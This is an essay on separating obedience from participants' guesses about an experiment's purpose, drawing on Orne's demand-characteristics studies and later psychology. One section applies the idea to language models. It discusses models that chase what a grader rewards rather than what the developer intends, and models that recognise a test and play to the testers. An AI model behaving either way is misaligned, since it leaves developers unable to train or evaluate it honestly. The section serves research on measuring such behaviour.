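# Telling deference to an authority apart from guesses about what the designer wants

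## What is the difference between obeying an authority and guessing what the designer wants?

To defer to an authority is to let someone else's wish or order decide what one does. An authority here is a person, institution or process whose stated preference or order might govern behaviour. Psychologists have studied deference in the laboratory since at least the 1940s, but people in an experiment deal with both an authority and a designer, meaning whoever set up the situation. Someone who does as the authority says may be deferring to it, or may have guessed what the designer hopes to see and acted on that guess. Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have much the same difficulty telling the two apart.

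An early case shows how many motives can lie behind one act. The psychiatrist Martin Orne wanted a task so dull that people would refuse it or soon stop, so that he could test whether hypnosis would make them continue. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes the pilot studies that Thomas Menaker ran to find one. Menaker gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked them to add every pair of neighbouring numbers. Each sheet took 224 additions, so the full stack required about 448,000. He took away the participant's watch, said he would return eventually, and left. After five and a half hours, Menaker gave up waiting for the participant to stop.

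Orne then made the task worse by having participants take a card from a pile after finishing each sheet. Every card had the same instruction, which was to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and go on to the next one. People still continued for several hours, with little open hostility. When asked about it afterwards, they explained the work as an endurance test or something similar. Orne had only three or four people in each group and called the work highly informal, so it cannot show how common such persistence is, but the persistence that did occur still needs explaining.

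### Five reasons to go on adding

Here, Menaker is the assistant and Orne is the experimenter. The participant may go on simply because the assistant said so, treating the assistant as a practical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a practical authority, whose directives are reasons for action, from a theoretical authority, whose judgments are reasons for belief. Robert Paul Wolff, whom the entry cites, held that obedience proper means doing what someone says because that person says it. Such a reason is content-independent, so the participant would have had just as much reason to copy the digits out if the assistant had asked for that instead of adding them. On Joseph Raz's influential account, the reason is also pre-emptive, meaning that the order excludes the tedium of the work from the participant's decision rather than outweighing it.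 An order need not exclude every other consideration. A manager's instruction can displace an employee's view that another method would be quicker and still leave the employee free to object that the job is dangerous.

Orne gives an example of how an experiment can give an instruction its force. He asked some acquaintances to do him a favour, and asked others to take part in a brief experiment. When they agreed, he asked them to do five push-ups. Those doing a favour asked "Why?", while those in the experiment asked "Where?"

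A participant may instead think that the assistant knows best. The assistant has presumably seen the plan of the study, so if he says that the sums are worth doing, they probably are. The participant then treats the instruction as evidence, as a patient treats a doctor's diagnosis. If the assistant admitted that he had no idea what the sheets were for, the participant would lose this reason to do the sums but would still be under orders to do them. The admission would therefore help separate trust in the assistant's judgment from plain obedience.

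A participant may also act on a guess about what the experimenter wants. For example, the participant decides that the study must be about endurance, supposes that the experimenter hopes to see a lot of it, and tries to show it. Orne coined the term "demand characteristics" for the cues participants use to guess what a study is about or what result the experimenter hopes for.

The wish to look good is easy to confuse with the wish to help, but they can lead to different behavior. A participant who wants the assistant or the experimenter to think well of her will avoid seeming lazy or stupid, while one who wants the study to succeed will look stupid if she thinks that will help. Orne thought his participants cared more about being useful than about their self-image, because they often asked him at the end whether they had ruined the experiment. However, someone worried about her own performance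 might ask the same question.

Last, the participant may have a preference that doesn't depend on what anyone else wants. Some people find arithmetic soothing, and others would rather add numbers than sit in a room with nothing to do.

Social psychologists usually use a coarser division, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. The paper defines normative influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another". Positive expectations are those that bring people closer when met and estrange them when disappointed, and "another" can be a person, a group or even oneself. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The paper's example of nearly pure informational influence is a measuring instrument.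 If a device that has never been wrong contradicts your eyes about which of two lines is longer, you may well change your mind, even though no one will think less of you if you don't.

Trust in the assistant's judgment is informational influence. The wish to look good is normative influence, and so is much of what people feel when they obey out of obligation or try to please an experimenter. Deutsch and Gerard's distinction therefore groups together several of the motives that matter here. Their way of separating the two influences, which they observed commonly occur together, is more useful than the distinction itself.

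Deutsch and Gerard borrowed a task from Solomon Asch, in which a person matches a line to one of three others after hearing several people give their answers. The others work for the experimenter, and on 12 of every 18 lines they agree on an answer that is plainly wrong. Deutsch and Gerard had students judge two series of 18, one with the lines in view and one from memory. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority. A second set of students averaged 5.92. They sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, so the others could not show disapproval. In Asch's work, people who judged alone averaged less than one error. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that much of the influence remains without social pressure, because people take the answers of others as evidence. A third set also sat behind partitions, but was told that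 the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, and seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group.

The groups were small, with 13 to 15 students each, and the separation was imperfect. Many of the students behind partitions did not realize that their answers were anonymous, so some social pressure probably contributed to the 5.92. The tickets may also have made the other players' answers look more careful and therefore more believable. Deutsch and Gerard discounted this possibility because everyone already seemed to be trying to answer correctly. A larger gap for the present question is that no condition varied what the experimenter seemed to want. All the students were told that they were in a study of perception, and a student who went along with the majority because that looked like the point of the exercise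 would be counted as a case of social influence like any other.

### The identification problem

If the assistant says to continue and the participant believes that the experimenter wants the same, all five reasons lead to the same act. Every explanation then predicts the same number of people continuing. This is an identification problem, because the explanations fit the data equally well and collecting more data of the same kind will not show which reason moved the participants.

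We can tell the accounts apart by looking at situations where they predict different behavior. The table below gives invented percentages of participants who continue in three imaginary groups. One group follows the assistant, one follows the experimenter, and one just likes adding.

| Assistant wants them to | Experimenter wants them to | Followers of the assistant | Followers of the experimenter | People who like adding |
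|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue | continue | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| continue | stop | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| stop | continue | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| stop | stop | 10% | 10% | 10% or 90%, depending on whether they stay when nobody wants them to |

The bottom right cell has two figures because someone who likes doing sums might or might not continue after both parties ask them to stop. Nothing below depends on which figure is right.

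When the assistant and the experimenter both want the participant to continue, 90% of each group continues, so the experiment can't tell the three groups apart. The two middle rows, where the assistant and the experimenter want opposite things, separate the accounts. When the assistant wants the work to continue and the experimenter wants it to end, the assistant's followers stay at 90% and the experimenter's followers fall to 10%. This row isn't enough by itself, because people who like adding are also at 90%. When the two wishes are swapped, the assistant's followers drop to 10%, while people who like adding stay at 90%. Subtracting the rate in the swapped row from the rate in the row above it gives +80 points for the assistant's followers, −80 for the experimenter's followers, and 0 for people who like adding.

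Real groups are mixtures. If 60 people in 100 follow the assistant and 40 follow the experimenter, 90% continue when both want them to, as before. When only the assistant wants them to continue, 58% do (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10), and when only the experimenter wants them to, 42% do. The 16-point difference shows which way the group leans, but not whether it contains two firm camps or a hundred people who each lean slightly towards the assistant.

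The wishes in the table have to be wishes as the participant understands them. In Orne's pilot studies, the assistant told participants to work on a task that Orne hoped they would abandon. The participants thought it was a test of endurance, so they believed the instruction matched his wishes and kept working. A researcher who wants to use the middle rows must therefore make participants believe that the experimenter's wishes differ from the assistant's instruction. This is hard because the assistant works for the experimenter, so people tend to infer the experimenter's wishes from what the assistant says.

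### When a guess is itself deference

The table sorts people by whose wish they follow, not by how they learned of it. The contrast between "obeying" and "guessing" mixes up these two questions. Social psychology textbooks usually define obedience as a response to commands, which would exclude every guess. Gibson (2019), in *Obedience without orders*, argues that this definition is too narrow, since people obey the law without a police officer telling them to. He proposes defining obedience as submission to the requirements of an authority, whether or not anyone voices them. His argument grew out of the experiments that began with Milgram (1963), in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks on an experimenter's instructions.

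On Gibson's definition, a participant who works out what the experimenter requires and then does it is deferring to the experimenter, just as if the experimenter had given a direct order. The assistant's wishes can also reach a participant either way, through an instruction or through a frown at an idle pencil. An experiment that only removes the explicit order changes how participants learn what is wanted, so it doesn't test whose wishes they follow.

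Gibson's broader definition seems right for what an experimenter requires but doubtful for what the experimenter only hopes for. In a study of a memory drug, the experimenter requires honest answers and hopes that the drug works. A participant who inflates her score makes the drug look effective but breaks the requirement to be honest, and it would be odd to call that obedience. Orne wrote that students want a study to succeed but also feel bound to report honestly, and that they may lean against the hoped-for result if it becomes too obvious. In the adding task, participants had no reason to tell requirements from hopes, since a study of endurance would both require them to carry on and benefit from their doing so.

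### The same problem in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. The developer is the organisation that builds it. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automated process called the grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the grader might run the model's code against a set of tests. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in its training, which lets researchers compare early and late versions. The user is the person who gives the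 model a task.

The user, the developer and the grader can each act as an authority. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list. The developer intends the model to write programs that work, and the grader gives high scores to programs that pass its tests. A working program satisfies all three. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that in such cases a model that follows the developer's intention behaves identically to one that follows whatever it believes the grader rewards. This corresponds to the top row of the table, with the grader in the assistant's place and the developer in the experimenter's. A model can also resemble the people who like adding, since it may write code in a certain style merely because the code in its pretraining text looked that way.

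Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers questions and acts as though the claim were true. Højmark and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

In Orne's laboratory, participants' guesses about what the designer wanted spoiled the experiment. A language model's designer is its developer, though, and developers would be glad to have a model that correctly worked out their intentions and acted on them. They worry about a model that follows the grader, which they built as a stand-in for those intentions and which may represent them poorly. Reinforcement learning may not expose or correct such a model, because the model earns high scores as long as it predicts the grader correctly.

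To create the cases in the middle rows of the table, a researcher has to make the model believe that the grader and the developer disagree. The obvious method is to state the disagreement in the model's instructions, but a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the testers want, in which case it is again guessing what the designer wants. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which further trains the model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true.

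## How did Orne test whether participants were acting on a guess about the study?

Orne could not run the hypnosis experiment he had planned because participants were so patient with the adding task. He tried other boring, pointless and unpleasant tasks, though none that involved severe pain or exhaustion, and in 1962 he reported that he still had not found one that people would refuse. Participants already did almost anything he asked without hypnosis, so hypnosis could add little.

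The participants believed they were taking an endurance test, which may be why they kept working, since even tearing up the finished sheets made sense as part of one. Orne also noticed that people cared whether a discomfort served the study. In *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966), he observed that a participant who will do a monotonous task for hours resents a needless fifteen-minute wait beforehand. Plain obedience doesn't explain this difference very well, since the experimenter imposes both the task and the wait.

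Orne compared guessing the purpose of an experiment to solving a problem, with the demand characteristics as the clues. These clues include campus rumours, the wording of the advertisement, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, can tell that the researcher expects a change. Clues can affect only the participants who pick them up, so soldiers may learn very little from a set-up that is transparent to psychology students.

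Participants' guesses about a study can produce behaviour that looks like an effect of the treatment. Orne (1971), in *The simulation of hypnosis*, recalls a study in which people watched hypnotised subjects whose dominant hand went rigid, which nobody had previously observed in hypnosis. When the watchers were later hypnotised, they tended to show the same rigidity.

Orne did not think researchers could remove the cues, because people look for a purpose even where there is none. Hiding the purpose doesn't help much either, because participants may expect to be deceived. One told him, "Psychologists always lie!" He therefore set out to learn what participants were guessing, and *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes three ways to do so. An ordinary control group goes through everything except the treatment, so the difference between the groups estimates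 the treatment's effect. A quasi-control is a comparison group that shows what participants could infer about a study. It helps the researcher examine the experiment itself, but its results don't directly measure the treatment's effect.

### Asking participants what they thought

The simplest quasi-control is an interview after the session, which Orne called the post-experimental inquiry. The interviewer first asks an open question about what the experiment was for. If the participant says she doesn't know, the interviewer presses her to guess. The interviewer later asks more specific questions, such as what the experimenter hoped to find and how other people might have reacted. Orne preferred an interviewer who did not know how the participant had behaved. The researcher then checks whether participants' guesses predict their behaviour better than the treatment does.

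Both the participant and the experimenter have reasons to keep such an interview short. A participant who admits to having seen through a deception may have wasted her time, because the experimenter will discard her results and have to find someone else. Orne called this shared reluctance to probe the "pact of ignorance". He imagines a researcher who has just repeated Asch's line-judging study and asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The participant says no, and neither of them pursues it.

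Honest answers can mislead as well. Suppose a researcher gives people a large dose of sodium amytal, a powerful sleeping drug, without saying what it is. They fall asleep, and on waking they say it was probably a sleeping pill. Their guesses match their behaviour, but the drug caused the sleep and the sleep caused the guesses. With a small dose, the researcher might find that only the people who said they had expected drowsiness became drowsy. Orne considered that more suggestive of an effect of expectation, but it would still be unclear whether the expectation came before the drowsiness.

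An inquiry can also make participants aware of what it asks about. In a verbal conditioning experiment, the researcher tries to make someone use certain words more often by rewarding their use, for example with a murmur of approval. A participant might notice the pattern only when the interviewer asks about it. She will then describe the rule correctly, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that she was following it deliberately during the experiment.

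Orne's remedy was to stop separate groups at different points and interview each as if the experiment were over. He advised against interviewing people midway and then letting them continue, since the questions would make them look for cues they might otherwise have missed. The remedy requires extra participants, and it shows what people had typically noticed by a given point, not what any particular person who finished the study had noticed. It also doesn't help with cues that people sense but can't put into words, which Orne suspected might have the greatest effect.

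### Describing the experiment without running it

In a non-experiment, which Henry Riecken proposed independently, the researcher recruits people from the same population as the real participants, shows them the room and the equipment, and reads them the instructions, but doesn't give them the treatment. In a drug study, they would see the pill but not take it. The researcher then asks them to complete the tests as though they had received the treatment.

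This method avoids the sodium amytal problem, because people who have not taken the drug can't base their guesses on its effects. It also produces scores that the researcher can compare directly with those of the real participants. Daryl Bem used the method in 1967 on studies of cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory about the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. Psychologists found the theory attractive partly because its predictions seemed to defy common sense. Bem described the experiments in detail to people who had not taken part, and their answers closely resembled the original results. Orne concluded that the findings were less surprising than Festinger's supporters had claimed, but not that the theory was false.

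Orne explains his reason with another imaginary drug study. A researcher tells people that they will receive three sleeping capsules, gives them nothing, and asks them to take a concentration test as if they had swallowed the capsules. They will probably do badly, and so will people who have actually taken three capsules of sodium amytal. The matching scores mean that the researcher can't tell the drug's effect from a good guess, not that the drug has no effect, since it does put people to sleep. The researcher could then describe the capsules as a treatment for blood flow instead. People who only heard this description would have no reason to do badly, but the drug would still impair those who took it.

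A match therefore means the cues were enough to tell people what to do, so guessing alone could explain how the real participants behaved. But Orne wrote that quasi-controls "can never prove" that the real participants used those cues. People whose only task is to guess will search for cues that a real participant might overlook or ignore.

A mismatch is more informative, but it isn't conclusive either. An experimenter who has given someone a strong drug may hover and look worried, but won't do this with someone who has only seen the pill. The two groups might therefore differ because they had different cues.

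### Asking people to fake it

Orne's third method deals with this by having the same experimenter treat both groups without knowing who is in which. He used it mostly to study hypnosis. As simulators, he chose people who had repeatedly failed to respond to hypnosis, preferably with several different hypnotists. One investigator asked them to pretend to be excellent subjects and fool a second investigator, who would hypnotize them. The hypnotist knew that some people would be faking but not which ones. The first investigator gave the simulators no coaching and told them to rely on what they knew about hypnosis and could pick up during the session. He also told them that the hypnotist would stop if he caught them, so they would know they were succeeding as long as he continued. They kept up the act until they were back with the first investigator, who asked what they had really experienced.

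People who respond well to hypnosis make poor simulators. They may slip into hypnosis while pretending, or be unable to say afterwards whether they were pretending. It matters just as much that the hypnotist doesn't know who is simulating. When Orne first asked people to simulate for a hypnotist who knew they were pretending, they smiled with embarrassment and kept stopping to ask whether they were doing it right. Once the hypnotist did not know, they became so convincing that Orne himself could not identify them better than chance. He had watched simulators perform for his colleagues and noted a dozen obvious mistakes, but the list didn't help him when he was the hypnotist.

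When simulators match hypnotised people, the conclusion depends on the claim being tested. Hypnotists had long said that hypnosis enabled people to do things they otherwise couldn't. Simulators performed many of the feats of strength and endured painful stimuli without flinching, which refutes the claim for those feats. Simulators also went as far as hypnotised people when an experimenter firmly told them to pick up a poisonous snake or take a coin out of nitric acid with their bare hands. Orne said that participants had correctly assumed that someone had made the tasks safe, an argument he also made about Milgram's experiments. Because unhypnotised people will do such things in a laboratory, this kind of compliance is not evidence that hypnosis gives the hypnotist special power.

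Even if simulators behave the same way as hypnotised people, the hypnotised people may not be pretending. Someone who can't feel a needle and someone who hides the pain may both sit still. Orne complained that sceptics took the lack of visible differences as proof that hypnosis was only simulation, while believers took it as proof that the simulators had been hypnotised. Both groups assumed that people who behave alike must have the same experience.

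When the two groups behave differently, the hypnotised people are evidently doing more than acting out what an unhypnotised person would expect of them. However, the simulators also differ from them in not responding to hypnosis and in having been told to deceive someone. Orne found that the simulators were more likely to answer "I don't know" to ambiguous questions, which might only reflect a faker's caution. He therefore recommended further control groups before attributing a difference to hypnosis.

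### Removing the treatment and keeping the cues

To test whether cues cause an effect, a researcher has to vary the cues and hold everything else constant. Orne and Karl Scheibe did this with sensory deprivation. Starting in 1951, researchers at McGill University and elsewhere gave people as little as possible to see, hear or touch by having them lie in quiet cubicles wearing goggles and cardboard sleeves, or float in water. Many reported vivid images, confusion and trouble concentrating. Orne noticed that the most dramatic effects tended to appear about two-thirds of the way through, whether the session lasted eight hours or three weeks. If the loss of sensation were responsible, the timing should have depended more on how many hours had passed.

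Orne's team first used quasi-controls. Interviews with people who had taken part in such studies showed that they had known what behaviour the researchers expected. Other people, who only guessed how they would respond, produced results much like the published ones. These findings made the cues a plausible explanation, and Orne and Scheibe (1964) then tested whether the cues alone could produce the symptoms.

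They recruited 20 male college students and assigned them alternately to two groups of ten. Every student spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with two comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and about 2,000 sheets of numbers he could add up if he liked. He could move about and hear footsteps, cars and birds, so the conditions did not amount to sensory deprivation.

For the first group, an experimenter in a white coat took a medical history and had each student sign a forbidding release form. A tray of drugs and instruments labelled "Emergency Tray" stood in view, and the room had a red alarm button students could press to get out. For the second group, the experimenter wore business clothes and told the students they were controls for a sensory deprivation study. They had no tray or button and could knock on the window to leave. The experimenter asked both groups to report any hallucinations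 or disorientation.

The students took tests on which earlier researchers had found effects of deprivation, all but one of them both before and after the four hours and the other only afterwards. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of the 14 scores. Six of the differences were significant at the 10% level Orne and Scheibe had chosen, where chance alone would produce one or two. A statistical test that combined all 14 scores gave p = 0.001. The first group also showed more of the symptoms that earlier studies had reported (p = 0.01), including walls that seemed to waver and numbers that blurred into inkblots. One student in that group pressed the alarm, but one of the controls also became upset and, three minutes before the end, knocked to be let out.

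The 10% threshold is lenient, and the 14 scores are not independent because they came from the same 20 people. The experimenter also gave the tests and interviews knowing which group each student was in, so unintended differences in treatment could have added to the effect. The controls had expectations as well. Students who know they are the comparison group may try to seem unaffected, so the study compares two sets of cues and has no group without cues.

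Even so, this is better evidence that cues matter than any quasi-control could provide, because Orne and Scheibe varied the cues and the students' behaviour changed. The study can't show how much of the original McGill results came from cues, since nobody in it was deprived of anything. Orne and Scheibe proposed that later researchers impose severe deprivation on everyone and give each group a different explanation of its purpose. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a much later study that still used the kind of alarm button they had criticised.

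It is also unclear whether the students were trying to give the experimenter what he wanted. Orne and Scheibe thought the students' discomfort was real. An emergency tray suggests that the experimenter expects trouble, but it also suggests that the room is dangerous, and a student who believes this may become anxious without any wish to help the study. That student and one who acts anxious to help the study are both responding to demand characteristics, but only the second is acting on a guess about what the designer wants.

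### Changing what participants hope for

Lawrence Gustafson and Orne examined participants' wishes more directly in a 1965 study of lie detection. An earlier experiment had found that people who thought the machine had caught them became harder to catch the next time. This result was odd because interrogators deliberately show suspects that the machine works. Orne learned from interviews that many students believed only habitual liars could beat a lie detector, so the students may have been hoping to be caught.

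Gustafson and Orne asked everyone to try to fool the machine. They told one group that it could not detect psychopaths or habitual liars, which gave an honest student a reason to want to be caught. They told the other group that only highly intelligent, stable and mature people could beat it. Each participant kept the number on a card secret while the machine measured changes in the electrical properties of their skin. After the first round, the experimenter told a random half of each group their correct number, as if the machine had caught them, and told the rest a wrong number. The responses to the secret number in the second round were as follows:

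| | Believed the machine had caught them | Believed they had fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoped to be caught | weaker response, harder to detect | stronger response, easier to detect |
| Hoped to fool it | stronger response, easier to detect | weaker response, harder to detect |

People whose hopes had come true responded less, whichever hope they had. The groups had not differed significantly in the first round, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the background information made no difference. The result also shows that cues can affect a bodily response that people don't ordinarily control. But the students probably hoped to prove something about themselves, either their honesty or their cleverness. Orne's term "demand characteristics" covers cues that appeal to this wish as well as cues about what the experimenter wants, so we can't tell from an effect of demand characteristics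 alone which kind of cue influenced people.

### What people do when they think nobody is watching

Behaviour meant only to satisfy an observer should stop when the observer leaves. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman included predictions of this kind in the theory he set out in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958). In compliance, a person goes along with someone to gain approval or avoid punishment, and should stop once the other person can no longer check. In identification, she goes along because she values the relationship, and should continue as long as it matters to her. In internalization, she accepts what the other person wants because it fits her own values, and should continue without either the observer or the relationship. Kelman first tested the theory on persuasive messages, as he recalled in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), so it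 was not originally about orders.

In *The disappearing hypnotist*, Evans and Orne (1971) applied the same logic to hypnosis. If a hypnotised person is playing a part for the hypnotist, she should stop when the hypnotist leaves. He has to leave without arousing suspicion, and walking out on someone in a trance looks like part of a test. In a first study, published in 1966, Evans and Orne had a tape recorder give the hypnotic instructions and then staged a power failure. The tape slurred to a halt while the participant was tapping a foot to imaginary music, with one arm supposedly stuck to the chair. The experimenter fiddled with the machine, muttered about the fuse and rushed out.

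Six of the participants were deeply hypnotised and six were simulators. Five of the simulators kept up the act for the full 30 minutes they were alone. They told the investigator who had recruited them that they had suspected a trick. The flaws were plain in hindsight, since the ceiling light had stayed on, another machine had gone on humming, and the room had an obvious one-way mirror. Most of the hypnotised participants came round after a while, but Evans and Orne refused to draw a conclusion from the difference because these participants might have noticed the same flaws.

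For the second study, the researchers cut the power to every light and machine in the room and replaced the mirror with a hole in the wall behind a silk-screen painting. This time, five of the six new simulators opened their eyes within seconds of the experimenter closing the door. They stayed alert for the whole 40 minutes and did things they would not have done in front of an observer. When the power returned and they heard footsteps, they put the "stuck" arm back on the chair, closed their eyes and resumed tapping.

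The six hypnotised participants came round slowly. On average they stopped tapping after 10.7 minutes, opened their eyes after 16.5 and moved the stuck arm after 19.2. Many looked confused. Across both studies, 11 hypnotised participants came round while alone, and 10 of them made no attempt to go back into hypnosis when the experimenter returned. The simulators expected a hypnotised person to behave differently, since they acted as if hypnosis would have lasted the whole time.

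The simulators served here mainly to test the deception. They had been watching for tricks, so if they believed in the power failure, the less suspicious hypnotised participants probably did too. Evans and Orne concluded that the hypnotised participants were not simply performing for an audience or acting out a popular idea of hypnosis. With six people in each group, that conclusion is reasonable for those participants but tentative for hypnosis in general. Some of the hypnotised participants may also have gone on tapping because they had not yet realised that they were alone, as they showed no immediate sign of noticing that the experimenter had gone. Evans and Orne also acknowledged that a person might be absorbed in a role without knowing it, and such a role need not end when the audience leaves.

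Orne also describes a test outside the laboratory session. Hypnotised participants received a suggestion to run a hand through their hair whenever they heard the word "experiment" during the next 48 hours. A secretary used the word as they left and again when they returned the next day. The most hypnotisable people responded to her as readily as they did to the hypnotist. All the simulators responded in front of the hypnotist, but none responded to the secretary on both days, which suggests they did not realise she was part of the study.

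The simulators stopped as soon as they thought that nobody could check, which resembles compliance as Kelman described it. But they could stop without disobeying the first investigator, because he had asked them to fool the hypnotist and they thought there was nobody left to fool. A researcher has to know whose wishes people were following, and whether those wishes still applied, to interpret what they do when an observer leaves.

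The same difficulty arises with Orne's adding task. Suppose Menaker's participants had stopped as soon as they were sure nobody would ever check the sheets. Someone who feared the assistant's disapproval would have stopped, and so would someone trying to impress the experimenter. Someone who felt bound by the instruction might have carried on, as might someone who enjoyed adding. Removing the observer shows whether behaviour depends on being seen, but not whether people were following the assistant or the experimenter.

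## What happens when researchers change participants' beliefs about the study's purpose?

Orne used interviews and simulators to learn what people could guess about a study, but people formed those guesses on their own. Participants who work out the hypothesis may also be more attentive or fonder of psychology than the others, and either trait might explain why they behave differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each participant is led to believe about the study.

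In the adding task, researchers would give everyone the same instruction from the assistant and vary what participants think the experimenter hopes to find. Orne and Scheibe came close to this design, but their emergency tray could frighten students as well as hint at what the experimenter expected. Later researchers tried to change the apparent purpose of a study with fewer side effects, either by removing a cue or by telling participants what the researchers expected.

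### A rearrangement that nobody seemed to intend

The psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether children understand that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes, a principle he called conservation. In one version, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Children under about seven often say that the longer row now has more. Piaget thought they could not yet reason about more than one feature at a time.

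But the child has just watched an adult change one of the rows on purpose and then ask about them, so she could reasonably suppose he wants to hear about the change. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested this possibility in 1974 with 80 children aged between four and six. The experimenter rearranged the materials deliberately in one condition, and a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed them, apparently by accident, in the other. Only 13 children (16%) answered correctly after the deliberate change, compared with 50 after the accidental one.

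JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments, has a later version from the laboratories of Judith Danovitch and Nicholaus Noles. The experimenter takes a bear out of a box and warns the child, "He likes to spoil the game." Some children see the bear move the checkers, and others see the experimenter move them. The results were similar to those of 1974, with 62% of children answering correctly after the bear moved the checkers and 12% after the experimenter did. This is a teaching demonstration, so it adds only a little support for the original finding.

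McGarrigle and Donaldson thought the experimenter's handling of the materials changed how the children understood his question. A child who sees the experimenter stretch a row may suppose that "more" means "longer". She then correctly answers a question he didn't mean to ask. She has guessed what the designer wants to know, which is different from guessing what he hopes to find and giving him that result. Someone who only counted wrong answers could not tell the two kinds of guess apart.

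The bear may also simply have distracted the children, an objection that Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)* attributes to Moore in 1986. A child watching the bear may miss the rearrangement and repeat her first answer, which happens to be correct. Researchers could check this by having the bear steal a counter. An attentive child should then say that the rows differ, while a distracted child would still say that they are the same.

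Samuel and Bryant removed a different cue, the repeated question. When an adult repeats a question that a child has just answered, the child may infer that her first answer was wrong. Samuel and Bryant therefore asked some children only once, after the change. According to a teaching handout on the study (ShortCutsTV, 2017), these children did better than those asked twice, at most ages and with most materials. Distraction by a toy bear can't explain this result, since the study didn't use one. But the handout also raises the possibility that answering the first question interferes with answering the second for reasons unrelated to the adult.

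Guesses about the adult probably don't explain every mistake. More than a third of the children in the JoVE demonstration still answered wrong when the bear moved the checkers, and in Samuel and Bryant's study older children did better on every version of the task.

### Separating an opinion from a payment

Adults may also change their answers because of what they think a study is really testing. In *Subjects' Attitudes Toward Psychological Research as a Determinant of Experimental Results*, Fenton (1971) describes an experiment on "evaluation apprehension" that Rosenberg published in 1965. This was Rosenberg's name for a participant's worry that the psychologist is judging her.

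Rosenberg started from an earlier study by Cohen, who had paid people between 50 cents and $10 to write essays in favour of a position they opposed. People who were paid more changed their opinions less, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts. Someone who is paid well has an obvious reason for writing the essay, so she has less need to persuade herself that she meant it.

Rosenberg suspected that participants in Cohen's study saw $10 as far too much for an essay. They might have decided that the psychologist was testing something else about them, such as whether money could buy their opinions, and held firm to look better. Rosenberg therefore presented the essay and the opinion questions as two unrelated experiments. People who received more money changed their opinions more, the reverse of Cohen's result.

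This supports Rosenberg's explanation, but the results come from two separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed. In his version, participants who no longer connected the payment with the opinion questions had less reason to worry about seeming corruptible, but also less reason to wonder what result the payment was meant to produce.

### Telling participants what the researchers expect

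A researcher can also tell participants what she expects, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, mostly recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The experiments covered 11 standard tasks from behavioural economics, such as the dictator game, in which each participant divided a dollar between themselves and someone else.

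De Quidt and colleagues added a sentence, which they call a demand treatment, to some participants' instructions. The weak version began, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will", and ended by saying they would give more (or, for other participants, less) than they normally would. The strong version told participants that they would "do us a favor" by giving more (or less) than normal. The weak version was truthful, because the researchers did expect people who read it to change their giving in the stated direction.

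De Quidt and colleagues were not trying to hide the purpose of the study. They wanted to push participants' guesses firmly in both directions and measure how far behaviour moved. They call what a person would do with no wish to please the researcher the natural action. Suppose that *a* is the average natural action, *a*⁺ is the average among people who read that the researchers want more, and *a*⁻ is the average among those who read that they want less. If the added sentences outweigh any hints already in the study, then:

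*a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺

Most experiments compare two conditions, and participants' guesses about the study's purpose can bias that comparison even with random assignment. De Quidt and colleagues imagine two versions of the dictator game with $10 to share. In one, the recipient knows that someone is deciding how much to give him, and in the other he doesn't. If the participant ignored what the experimenter might want, he would give $4 in both. But in the first version he thinks she wants generosity and gives $5, and in the second he thinks she wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experimenter finds a $5 effect when the real effect is zero, because the treatment changed the participant's guess.

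To allow for this, the bounds on a treatment effect take the worst case in each direction. With 1 for the treated group and 0 for the comparison group:

*a*₁⁻ − *a*₀⁺ ≤ *a*₁ − *a*₀ ≤ *a*₁⁺ − *a*₀⁻

In one of the 11 tasks, for example, participants pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair. Some received no pay for their points, and others received one cent per 100 points. The table gives the average points in the experiment that used the strong sentences, calculated from de Quidt and colleagues' rounded averages.

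| | Asked to work less hard | No added sentence | Asked to work harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay for points | 1,020 | 1,364 | 1,620 |
| One cent per 100 points | 1,796 | 1,904 | 1,968 |

The ordinary estimate, from the middle column, is that pay adds 540 points (1,904 − 1,364). The lower bound compares paid people who were asked to slow down with unpaid people who were asked to speed up, a difference of 176 points (1,796 − 1,620). The upper bound reverses the requests, and the difference is 948 points (1,968 − 1,020). Pay made people work harder even under the least favourable assumption about participants' guesses, but the size of its effect is quite uncertain.

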